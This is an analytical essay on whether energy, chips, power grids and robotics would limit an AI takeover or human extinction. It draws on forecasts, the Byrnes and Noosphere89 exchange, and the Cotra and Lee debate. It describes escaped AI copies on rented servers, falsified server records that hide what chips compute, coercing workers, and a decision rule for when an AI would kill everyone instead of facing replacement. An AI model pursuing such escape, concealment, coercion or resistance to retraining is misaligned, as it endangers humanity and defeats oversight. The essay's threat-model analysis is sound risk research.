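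Another method compares chips with brains directly. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's inference chips could run only about 100,000 workers, at five chips per worker. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and nobody knows whether AI software would need more or less computing power than a brain to do the same work. Reasonable guesses for early human-level AI range from a cautious five chips per worker to an optimistic 0.07.

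### The argument from the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, offers the most developed argument that physics would slow a takeover. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the practical limits of how energy-efficient a physical computer can be. If so, once engineers match the brain's efficiency, an AI that redesigned its own hardware would have little left to gain. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, an AI might very quickly improve its hardware a million-fold.

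The argument turns on a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. In 1961 he argued that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, almost seven million times the minimum. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison and concluded that the brain uses about a million times the minimum.

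Cannell answers in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that an operation in the brain involves more than erasing one bit. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, multiplies and adds analogue signals, which he says takes far more energy than flipping a switch between 0 and 1. In his view, sending signals along wires is the largest use of energy in both brains and chips. Accounting for the energy used in both processes removes most of Yudkowsky's gap.

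Hardware efficiency matters a great deal for a sudden takeover. Cannell imagines a superintelligence with the combined thinking power of 10 billion people. At 10 kW for each human equivalent, it would need 100,000 GW, almost 28 times the world's electricity. With hardware a million times more efficient, it would need only 0.1 GW, which one small power plant could supply. Cannell makes the same point in the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a contest to find errors in his argument. There he uses a limit of 5,000 GW for the whole world, which would run 250 million AGIs at 20 kW each.

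Physicists have doubted that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length, which he expected to be very inefficient. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, makes the same case at length. In the discussion of that reply, Cannell accepted that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", meaning computers built on the principles of today's chips. This narrower claim is the one that matters for the next few years, because an AI would first have to invent and manufacture any radically different kind of computer.

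Even if Cannell is right about hardware, an AI could still far outperform people by using more energy than a brain does. If a system better than any living scientist needed 10,000 times the power of a human brain, or 200 kW, one gigawatt would run 5,000 such systems.

Software could also improve while the chips stay the same. *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address how well a system's learned algorithms suit important tasks. This can matter a lot, as it does in people, since a great mathematician's brain uses about as much energy as anyone else's.

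It is also unclear how many minds a takeover would need. One critic on LessWrong thought that 10 billion was at least 100,000 times too high and that even 10 million simulated people would probably be enough. Cannell was answering a scenario in which an AI on ordinary chips rewrites its own code and soon surpasses everyone put together. His argument makes that scenario much less plausible, but it does little to rule out a takeover by millions of AI workers.

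### Doubts about giant clusters

In June 2024 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raised a more practical objection in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, in the magazine Nautilus. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a 10 GW computing cluster by 2028 and a 100 GW one by 2030. Hossenfelder replied that this would require new power plants, mines and factories for every component, as well as plans and permits, all of which depend on slow human work. She thought anyone who believed in a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years had lost touch with reality.

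Companies have since built faster than her article suggests, though no site is close to 100 GW. Epoch AI expected the largest data centre, Colossus 2, to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, which takes roughly 1 GW. The record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If that continued, the first 10 GW site would open in 2029 and the first 100 GW site in early 2032. Aschenbrenner's dates would then be one to two years too early.

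The trend may not continue that long. Epoch AI notes that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, and that the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy. So Hossenfelder may still be right about a single 100 GW cluster.

Copies of a finished model can run in many places, so the total power available to AI data centres matters more than the size of the largest site. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if current growth continues. The IEA's main projection is far lower, at 465 terawatt-hours a year for AI-focused data centres worldwide, an average of 53 GW. Some critics consider the IEA too cautious, but even its figure is triple the electricity that AI used in 2025.

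### How cheap a human-level worker could become

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, thinks such a system may need about one chip or less per human equivalent, even while it keeps learning. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is also a common estimate for the brain, so one chip would be about enough if programmers found algorithms as good as the brain's. But nobody has found such algorithms yet, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

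AI chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's data centres show a similar change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2023 at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s on 0.2 GW of power capacity, or about 500,000 per gigawatt. By the end of 2025 it had 1.7 million on 1.9 GW, or about 900,000 per gigawatt. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, one gigawatt would support about five times as many AI workers after five years, even without better software.

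Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, gives the best-known estimate of how many copies of an AI could run at once. He assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could instead run several hundred million copies for a year. He compared this with the world's 5 billion people of working age and concluded that AI could threaten civilisation without being any smarter than humans.

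The result depends heavily on the size of the training run, which Karnofsky assumed would be 10,000 times larger than the biggest recent ones. With a 10²⁶ FLOP training run and the same computing needed to run each copy, the estimate falls to about 30,000 copies for a year. So if human-level AI arrives soon and takes little computing to train, the company that builds it will have fewer chips to run it on, whereas after years of further construction a huge number of copies could appear almost at once.

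We can check whether the power supply would allow Karnofsky's scenario. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so finishing a 10³⁰ FLOP training run in a year would take about 80 million H100s using 110 GW. That is a very large amount of power, but not an absurd one. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year for the next ten years, the same run would need only about 4 GW. Energy therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of millions of copies by the mid-2030s, but it is much less certain that each copy could run on so little computing.

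AI copies that think faster can also make up for having fewer of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do at normal speed. If a company's compute kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, 6% of it at the end of 2027 would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so each would have to do the thinking of about 30 people. The forecast therefore depends mostly on large software improvements by that date.

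### Concentration as a weak point

Most AI chips are in places that people can find and switch off. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites in its database *AI data centers*, and these sites hold an estimated 44% of the total. A 1 GW site draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, so the local power company knows where it is.

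If people cut the power to sites with 44% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents would remain. At one H100-equivalent per worker, the AI population would fall from 16 million to 9 million. That would be a severe setback, but it would not end a takeover attempt unless people also switched off the remaining chips, which would require many companies and governments to cooperate.

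Concentration helps most while AI models need many linked chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least 13 chips with fast connections between them. An escaped copy could not run on a home computer, but it could run on two rented servers, which would use less than 20 kW and would not be noticed on a satellite image.

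Training a successor in secret would be much harder, because training the largest models takes hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers could link distant sites by fibre-optic cable. An Epoch AI study describes a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites, but each site would still need almost a gigawatt.

An escaped AI would therefore find it easier to survive than to grow. A million AI workers running on one chip each would need 1.4 GW, far too much to hide in one building. They would be harder to find if they were spread over a thousand ordinary data centres, but the AI would have to rent or steal space in all of them without raising suspicion. If Byrnes is right that one chip can run a human-level mind, these limits offer less protection, because even a small business could own enough hardware to run several.

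Karnofsky agrees that people could shut down the few areas where most of the servers are if they realised that AI systems were trying to defeat them. He expects the AI systems to prepare for this by setting up a safe base, for example by persuading or paying people to rent servers for them. Or they could stay where they are and fake the records, so that a company's own servers seemed to be doing ordinary work. Having most servers in a few areas would not help people against this second method until somebody discovered the fraud. People can locate a data centre in a satellite image, but they can't tell from the image what its chips are calculating.

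Limiting the use of AI would not necessarily solve the problem either. Karnofsky considers a world in which people let human-level AI use only a small share of the available chips. The researcher Carl Shulman calls the remaining chips "dry tinder", because an escaped AI could multiply quickly if it managed to rent or hack them. Such a supply of chips already exists, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute.

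### Which AI populations energy rules out

For the next few years, the world won't have enough energy and chips to run billions of human-level AI workers unless each one needs only a small fraction of a chip. At ten chips per worker, matching the human workforce would take more than twice as much energy as the world now gets from all sources. An AI could not suddenly out-think all of humanity on today's hardware without software far more efficient than any we know how to write.

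Energy limits do not rule out thousands or even millions of AI workers. *Counting AGIs* points out that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI, so a similar number of human-level AI workers should speed it up substantially. Even if each needed 100 chips, 10,000 AI researchers would need a million chips and 1.4 GW of power, and OpenAI already had more than that at the end of 2025. The first human-level AIs could therefore help design their successors while there were still few of them, although progress might stall for other reasons.

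Tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers are possible by about 2030, but only on favourable assumptions. If each worker needed one H100, 100 GW would run 70 million of them, or about 270 million if chips became 40% more efficient every year until then. If each needed 100 H100s, the same power would run fewer than 3 million.

The limit is therefore mostly a delay. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about two years. If human-level AI workers need ten times as many chips as expected, people get roughly two more years to improve their defences before the AI population reaches any given size. During that time, the AI systems would also depend on people to run the power plants and repair the grid, no matter how many copies the chips could support.

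## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

However many AI workers the world's chips could support, those chips currently depend on people to dig up fuel, repair power lines, replace broken servers and make new ones.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) describes what it would take for an AI population to be self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and multiplying if every human died. She defines the population to include software, chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

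The definition depends on where machines are as well as what they can do. AI models might be able to run a power plant through robots while people still ran all the plants. If those people died, the models might not get enough robots to the plants in time. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because companies will race to automate. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do a few scattered jobs and nobody knows how replaceable they are. An AI considering killing those people wouldn't know either, and it wouldn't survive if it wrongly judged them replaceable.

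### The chain behind a running chip

Some links in this chain would fail in minutes and others in years. Cooling is the most urgent. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a 1 GW data centre has to get rid of about 1 GW of heat. If the pumps and fans stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes. The pumps, fans and chips all depend on the grid, which depends on power plants with fuel and working controls.

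Repairs can wait longer, because servers, transformers and pumps wear out over months or years. A robot that replaces a part needs spares. Once those run out, the robot needs the factory that makes the part, the factory's suppliers, and the mines that supply them. Trucks, trains and ships connect all of these, and many of them burn fuel from refineries. Refineries need electricity, so the supply chain also depends on the power plants.

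Growing would require more than keeping existing systems running. Cotra thinks an AI population might first make its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it had used up those gains, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. In the long run it would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms and the heat and pollution from its own industry.

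### How long the grid would last

The supply of electricity on a grid has to match demand at every moment. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes how the American grid company does this for 67 million people. Its operators tell power plants to raise or lower their output, keep the current at 60 cycles a second, watch for overloaded lines and hold plants in reserve for breakdowns.

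Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, found that human operators take most control actions on the power grid, coordinating by voice with field crews and other control centres. Some equipment has no remote control, so a crew has to drive out and turn a crank. When an overloaded line disconnects, its power flows through other lines, which may then overload too. Operators have 15 minutes to correct the most dangerous breaches of the grid's limits, even if that means blacking out some customers.

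A capable AI could probably learn the desk work of running a power grid. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, requires certified human operators in control rooms under its standard *PER-003-2*, but that requirement is regulatory, not physical. Field work is harder to replace because someone has to deliver coal and get to broken switches.

The most detailed estimate of what would happen if everyone stopped working comes from Una's answer to a question about a zombie film, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* Una drew on many months spent in power-plant control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators and pipeline experts.

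| Type of plant | Likely running time without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Fuel bunkers run empty, and critical alarms need a response every 1 to 3 hours |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that requires an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid would fail before many of its plants did, because each plant that shuts down makes it harder to keep the rest in balance. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic also expected fossil-fuel plants to shut down within a day in a similar scenario. These are educated guesses, and Una's dates from the years after the North American blackout of August 2003, when coal supplied about half of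 American electricity. Coal supplies far less now, and wind and solar plants need no fuel deliveries.

But plants that need no fuel can still bring down a grid. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, investigated and attributed the blackout to many interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect automatically, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. Operators were manually switching some of the equipment that limits voltage, which slowed their response.

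The blackout shows how much work it takes to restart a grid, but not how long an unstaffed grid would last, because the control rooms were fully staffed that day. Most large power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Portugal had two that didn't. Both failed at first, then started at 16:11 and 17:26, about four and five hours after the collapse (ENTSO-E, 2025). Engineers extended the supply outwards from these plants and reconnected the lines to Spain. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. If everyone had been dead, the grid would have stayed off unless machines could do the same work.

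Killing only some of the workers might be enough to cause a collapse. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) describes how PJM isolated a group of its operators for 11 weeks in 2020 because such specialised staff are hard to replace. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies absence through illness as the main strain that pandemics put on electricity companies, and warns that a company could lose knowledge that only its experienced workers have. Grids kept running through COVID-19, but that doesn't show they would survive a far deadlier disease. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends planning safe housing at vital workplaces, and backup ways to meet basic needs if infrastructure collapses anyway. An AI that used a pandemic as a weapon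 would endanger its own electricity supply.

An AI that prepared carefully could last much longer than a day. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators have time to cut off whole districts, split the grid into small islands and disable alarms that would shut plants down. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more without refuelling. Coal plants usually have 45 to 60 days of fuel, which they could stretch to six months by producing less power. An AI might keep only a few data centres next to hydroelectric dams. However, these longer estimates assume skilled operators are still at work, so the AI would need robots or cooperative people at every site it wanted to keep.

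### How long AI could go without new chips

Chip factories (fabs) tolerate interruptions even less well than power grids do. A silicon wafer goes through up to 1,000 precise steps over several months. Business Today's *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (2026) lists labour unrest alongside earthquakes and power cuts as events that can permanently damage wafers. In June 2019, a memory-chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, lost power for 13 minutes. The owners expected full recovery to take about a month, and *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* (Shilov, 2019) reports that one of them, Western Digital, lost about half of a normal quarter's supply. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Hwaseong Chip Plant Out of Order for 3 Days* reports that the South Korean plant was expected to need two or three days to recover from a one-minute power cut.

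A fab with its own generators still depends on its suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly had to stop production at its Arizona fab for several hours because its industrial gas supplier lost power. The fab itself still had electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*.

Chip production would therefore stop almost immediately without people, but this would not stop the AI systems, because they could keep using the chips they had. Suppose they began with the equivalent of 16 million H100s, the estimated stock in operation at the end of 2025, and one chip in ten failed every year. After ten years they would still have

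16 million × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 million

An AI with electricity could survive for years without a fab, but it could not survive for a week without power. When it killed the last person, it would only have to be confident that it could still build a chip industry before its stock of chips ran down.

### The argument from dependence

An AI that needs to keep operating therefore has a reason to spare the people who maintain it until it can maintain itself, or has a safe way to become able to once they are gone.

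The argument is strong, but it compares two risks, and the AI might sometimes prefer to kill people early. Let *s* be the AI's chance of surviving and rebuilding if it kills everyone now, and let *h* be its chance of holding on to its position if it leaves people alive until it no longer needs them. If it values both successes equally and cares about nothing else, it should kill everyone now only when

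s > h

An AI with a 10% chance of rebuilding and a 60% chance of holding on should wait. If its developers are about to replace it and its chance of holding on is only 5%, it should take the 10% chance of rebuilding, even though it would probably destroy itself. But an AI in such a weak position is also unlikely to have the means to kill everyone. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that misjudges what it needs or whose goal doesn't require it to survive.

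Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, adds that people could interrupt an AI's attempt to become self-sufficient. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, he argues that people would see an ordinary robotic infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. Until then, the AI would depend on constant electricity and a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or cut off, and rival AI systems might catch up. Tiny self-copying machines would avoid most of these problems because they could grow unseen within weeks and work without human help. Turchin thinks this is why such machines are so prominent in stories about AI killing everyone.

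Turchin then asks whether an AI could manage without people. In his alternative scenario, it takes power in one country by working through human politicians, builds robots there that build more robots, and only then attacks the rest of the world. He thinks chip fabs would be the hardest part and that construction might take around a year, but he gives no calculation for that figure. He also says the infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, preferably underground. An economy that size would need enormous amounts of fuel and ore and would give off as much heat as today's industry, so neighbouring countries would notice it. Turchin concedes that hiding it could be difficult.

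The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that people would attack a robot factory because they could see it. They would attack it only if they thought it was a threat. If companies build the factories to make money, governments will see them going up and may well subsidise them. Visibility therefore protects us much less against an AI that waits to use our industry than against one that suddenly builds its own.

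### The exchange over salvaged chips

Byrnes, who thinks one chip may be enough for a human-level AI, argued on LessWrong with a commenter called Noosphere89 about whether an AI would depend on people. Byrnes imagined a superintelligence that quickly earns or steals a lot of money and breaks into computers worldwide. It then uses payment, persuasion, threats or trickery to get people to stop rival AI projects and release pandemics. He thought it wouldn't matter much if the grid began to fail, because the AI could rebuild from a single chip connected to a solar panel, with a remotely operated robot that could make more robots and collect more chips and panels.

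Noosphere89 replied that the robots and panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Even small disruptions can break long supply chains, and a takeover violent enough to disempower people would be a very large one. An AI that had not automated the economy first would have little computing power left and fewer easily reached resources. Noosphere89 thought it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

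Byrnes then asked Noosphere89 to imagine that every human dies at the same moment, leaving one AI about as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and has two remotely operated robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and panel, and they can build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes asked what would break in weeks or months.

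Byrnes pointed out that solar cells can work for 30 years and that graphics chips reportedly last for decades. An AI that could not replace its chips would keep them clean and cool. Houses on every street contain usable chips, and he thought data centres held hundreds of millions more. If one robot broke, another could repair it. Students have already built remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Byrnes accepted that it would take a long time before the AI copies could run a chip industry, but he thought they would have enough time because nobody would be left to oppose them.

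He also expected their chip industry to be much simpler than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs low. Today's most advanced fabs project patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are extremely hard to build. Electron-beam machines are far simpler and can draw even finer patterns, but they are too slow for mass production. Byrnes suggested that an AI could fill enormous buildings with millions of them, which would make no commercial sense today.

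Noosphere89 answered that power generators would break down within weeks or months and that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most and unable to carry out any of its other projects. In support, Noosphere89 linked to two Reddit discussions, one of them in a forum about surviving zombies. The claim was reasonable, and Una's estimate is even more pessimistic, but it missed the point of Byrnes's example. As Byrnes pointed out, he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He admitted that many household solar systems shut off automatically when the grid fails, but he thought a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels.

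Noosphere89 had not realised that the AI in the example ran on solar power alone. Given that assumption, Noosphere89 agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully, and that a misaligned AGI was therefore an existential threat.

### What the example assumes

Byrnes won the argument about whether everything must fail within weeks, but his example assumes a good deal about the AI and its robots.

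In Byrnes's scenario, the AI has to fit on a chip that robots can find in a house. Today's largest models are too large for that, because a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s, and home graphics cards have much less memory than an H100. Byrnes deliberately assumes a brain-like AI that needs far less hardware. The hundreds of millions of data-centre chips he counts must include many weak or old ones, because all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of only about 20 million H100s.

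One solar panel would not be enough to run an H100 GPU, which needs about 1,400 watts with its server and cooling. A household panel rated at 400 watts produces perhaps 70 watts on average after allowing for nights and clouds, so each H100 would need about 20 panels, plus batteries to run all night. Those panels would cover roughly the roof of a large house, so needing them would make the work slower but not impossible.

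The robots matter more. Suppose each robot builds new ones at an average rate *b* and breaks beyond repair at an average rate *d*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the robots eventually die out, however many there are at the start. If *b* is greater, and the robots fail independently, the chance that *n* of them die out before they can multiply is

(d/b)ⁿ

If robots build new robots twice as fast as they break, a population that starts with two has a 25% chance of dying out. With 20 robots, the chance is about one in a million. Byrnes expected a real AI to have many chips and robots in many places, so bad luck with the first two isn't a serious objection. It is much less clear that robots would build new ones faster than they break. Cheap robots that can cook a meal show that a good enough mind can do useful work with poor hands, but cooking is much easier than making motors, gears and batteries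 from scrap.

The AI would also face a rough deadline, because solar cells last about 30 years. If Noosphere89 were right that recovery takes at least 300 years, the AI would run out of working panels long before it finished. It would have to learn to make crude panels and chips within a few decades, then use those to make better ones. The slow electron-beam machines would help with one stage of chip making, but the AI would still need very pure silicon, chemicals and gases. A single missing input can stop a fab, as happened in Arizona.

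Byrnes assumes that everyone dies at once to simplify the argument, and doesn't claim this is realistic. If a few thousand people survived and understood what had happened, they could destroy any robots and solar panels they found. The AI would have to hide or defend its machines during the years when losing them would set it back most.

A capable AI might be able to arrange all of these conditions in advance, but even a successful rebuild would mean giving up most of the world's computing power for years or decades. An AI that could keep the existing economy running would usually be better off doing so.

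### Taking control while still needing people

People could keep doing the physical work for an AI that had taken control. Planned Obsolescence mentions that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. Most of these people would not have to know who they were working for. A power-plant engineer already works for owners she may never meet, and she would probably keep coming to work if their instructions began to come from an AI. People who did know might continue for money, out of fear, because they agreed with the AI's aims, or because their own families needed the electricity.

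Workers who found out would have some power to resist. Grid operators can already disconnect customers in an emergency, so they could cut off a data centre without blacking out a city, provided the AI had not taken over their controls. But one operator who refuses to cooperate can be replaced, and a data centre can have its own power plant. Resistance would work best if many workers acted together, but they would need to agree on what was happening and trust each other's messages. An AI that controlled much of the world's communications could make both difficult.

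An AI could also wait while companies replaced human workers for profit. Cotra expects AI developers, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because this would be faster and cheaper. Nobody would have to intend a takeover for this to happen. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this automation would take, but even if it took decades, an AI with a long-term goal might wait.

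Noosphere89 considers this a plausible way for people to lose, but still thinks it is good news that the AI would have to wait. In this view, the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that humans are no longer needed. Meanwhile, people have time to improve their controls on AI, and copies that escape from the big data centres can't achieve much. The AI could also lose its chance by waiting, because developers may discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer model with different goals.

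An AI might also control people without killing them. In the LessWrong exchange, Byrnes asked why an AI could not become a dictator as Joseph Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence or charm. Noosphere89 replied that Stalin had waited a long time, already held a powerful office and built a group of loyal allies. He also took over a state that other people had built. This reasonably explains why seizing power is difficult, but it doesn't show that an AI must be self-sufficient first. Stalin ruled people on whom he depended completely for food, weapons and electricity. Turchin likewise accepts that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people.

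Human dictators, however, can threaten people in person or through loyal police. An AI without robots would need human enforcers, who might turn on it, and its data centres would remain easy to find. It might have to offer people a reasonably good life to keep them working. They might still have lost control permanently, but they would be alive and have something to bargain with.

### Why extinction is harder than takeover

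If AI systems need people to keep running, that reduces the risk of extinction much more than the risk of takeover, because an AI that had taken over could use the people it needed but couldn't kill them all. However, it might need far fewer people than are alive now, so it could still kill a great many of the rest.

AI systems' dependence on human workers could stop protecting people once the systems were able to replace those workers. Suppose AI systems take control while they still need people. They have an 80% chance of keeping control until they become self-sufficient, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if they do. The chance of extinction following the takeover is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, compared with 50% if they had been self-sufficient from the start. In this example, dependence reduces the chance of extinction by a fifth, only because people might win back control before the systems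 become self-sufficient.

An AI's dependence on people can also make a takeover less likely to succeed, since people can refuse to work, cut off power or stop supplying chips. But they would have to recognise the threat while the AI still needs their work. Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to become more self-sufficient, because any system that attempted a takeover soon would have to do this. However, companies automating their power plants and fabs for ordinary reasons would produce many of the same signs.

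## How fast machines could replace human labour

An AI population can be self-sufficient only when machines can do all the physical work needed to supply its chips and electricity. In a 2026 conversation in Asterisk, Cotra said she thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

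Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years earlier he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots travel along pavements to deliver lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a mix of repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. He expects Waymo's self-driving taxis will also take years to spread, even though the software now works.

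Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and office work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She also thinks superintelligent systems could bypass robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines, and she finds it hard to give this possibility a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades.

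### Hands and minds

Most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work, and the two sides disagree about whether the robots' hardware or software is the main problem. If it's the software, an update could make every existing robot useful at once, but if it's the hardware, engineers have to design better robots and factories have to build them.

Lee thinks robot bodies fall far short of human ones. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, brought up roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could compensate for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and laser ranging to their cameras.

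Cotra thinks minds are the bigger problem, and there is some historical evidence for her view. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no feeling. Crude hands are evidently enough for a lot of work if the mind controlling them is capable. But a self-sufficient AI population has to get every essential job done, including any that can't be done with a hook. Lee suggests that if cheap, reliable robots with bad hands were plentiful, people could bring some of these jobs within their reach by redesigning the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

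### The cost of keeping robots working

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the job of one person at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Lee worries about a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. In that week it does 168 hours of work, worth about $5,000. If each repair costs more than that, the robot never pays for itself, however cheap it was to buy. Binder cites a price of around $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, but a low price doesn't show how long a robot will last in a factory. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, treats a working prototype, mass production and long-term maintenance as separate challenges, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report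 rapid revenue growth* (2026).

An AI that wanted to survive might accept robots that no company could run at a profit. Lee grants that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could use ones that broke every week and keep replacing them. This gets harder with millions of robots, because repairs also take labour. If each robot needs more hours of repair than it works between breakdowns, the fleet can't maintain itself.

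### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. People pick up this *tacit knowledge* on the job and seldom write it down.

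Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before any crisis, because automating those jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be that profitable, since fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already and keep people mainly to deal with problems. Collier answers that a shortage of trained people is holding back new American fabs. The shortage would make automation more valuable, but it also suggests that the knowledge is hard to pass on.

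Toyota's experiments show how a company might record such skills. Its wheeled robot ELEY learns by repeating workers' movements. Minfin's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026) reports that it learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. Toyota plans to share training data between its plants in different countries. Human experts can't pass on their skills this way, so each new engineer has to learn the job again. But nobody can show a robot 1,500 examples of a fault that happens once a year, so for rare faults Cotra's case depends on AI that learns from very few examples. She expects such AI within 10 years.

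### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of most jobs and hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. He thinks people would still be needed for a long time because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, that person has to be at the mine.

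Binder's answer to this concerns growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Even if he is right about growth, an economy that still needed people for some tasks would stop without them, however much it had grown. The need for people in the last few tasks may therefore do a great deal to prevent extinction even if it barely slows growth.

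The number of people an AI population needs matters as much as the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If machines did 99% of the work now done by the world's 3.5 billion workers, about 35 million people could do the rest, and the parts of the economy that AI needs would require fewer.

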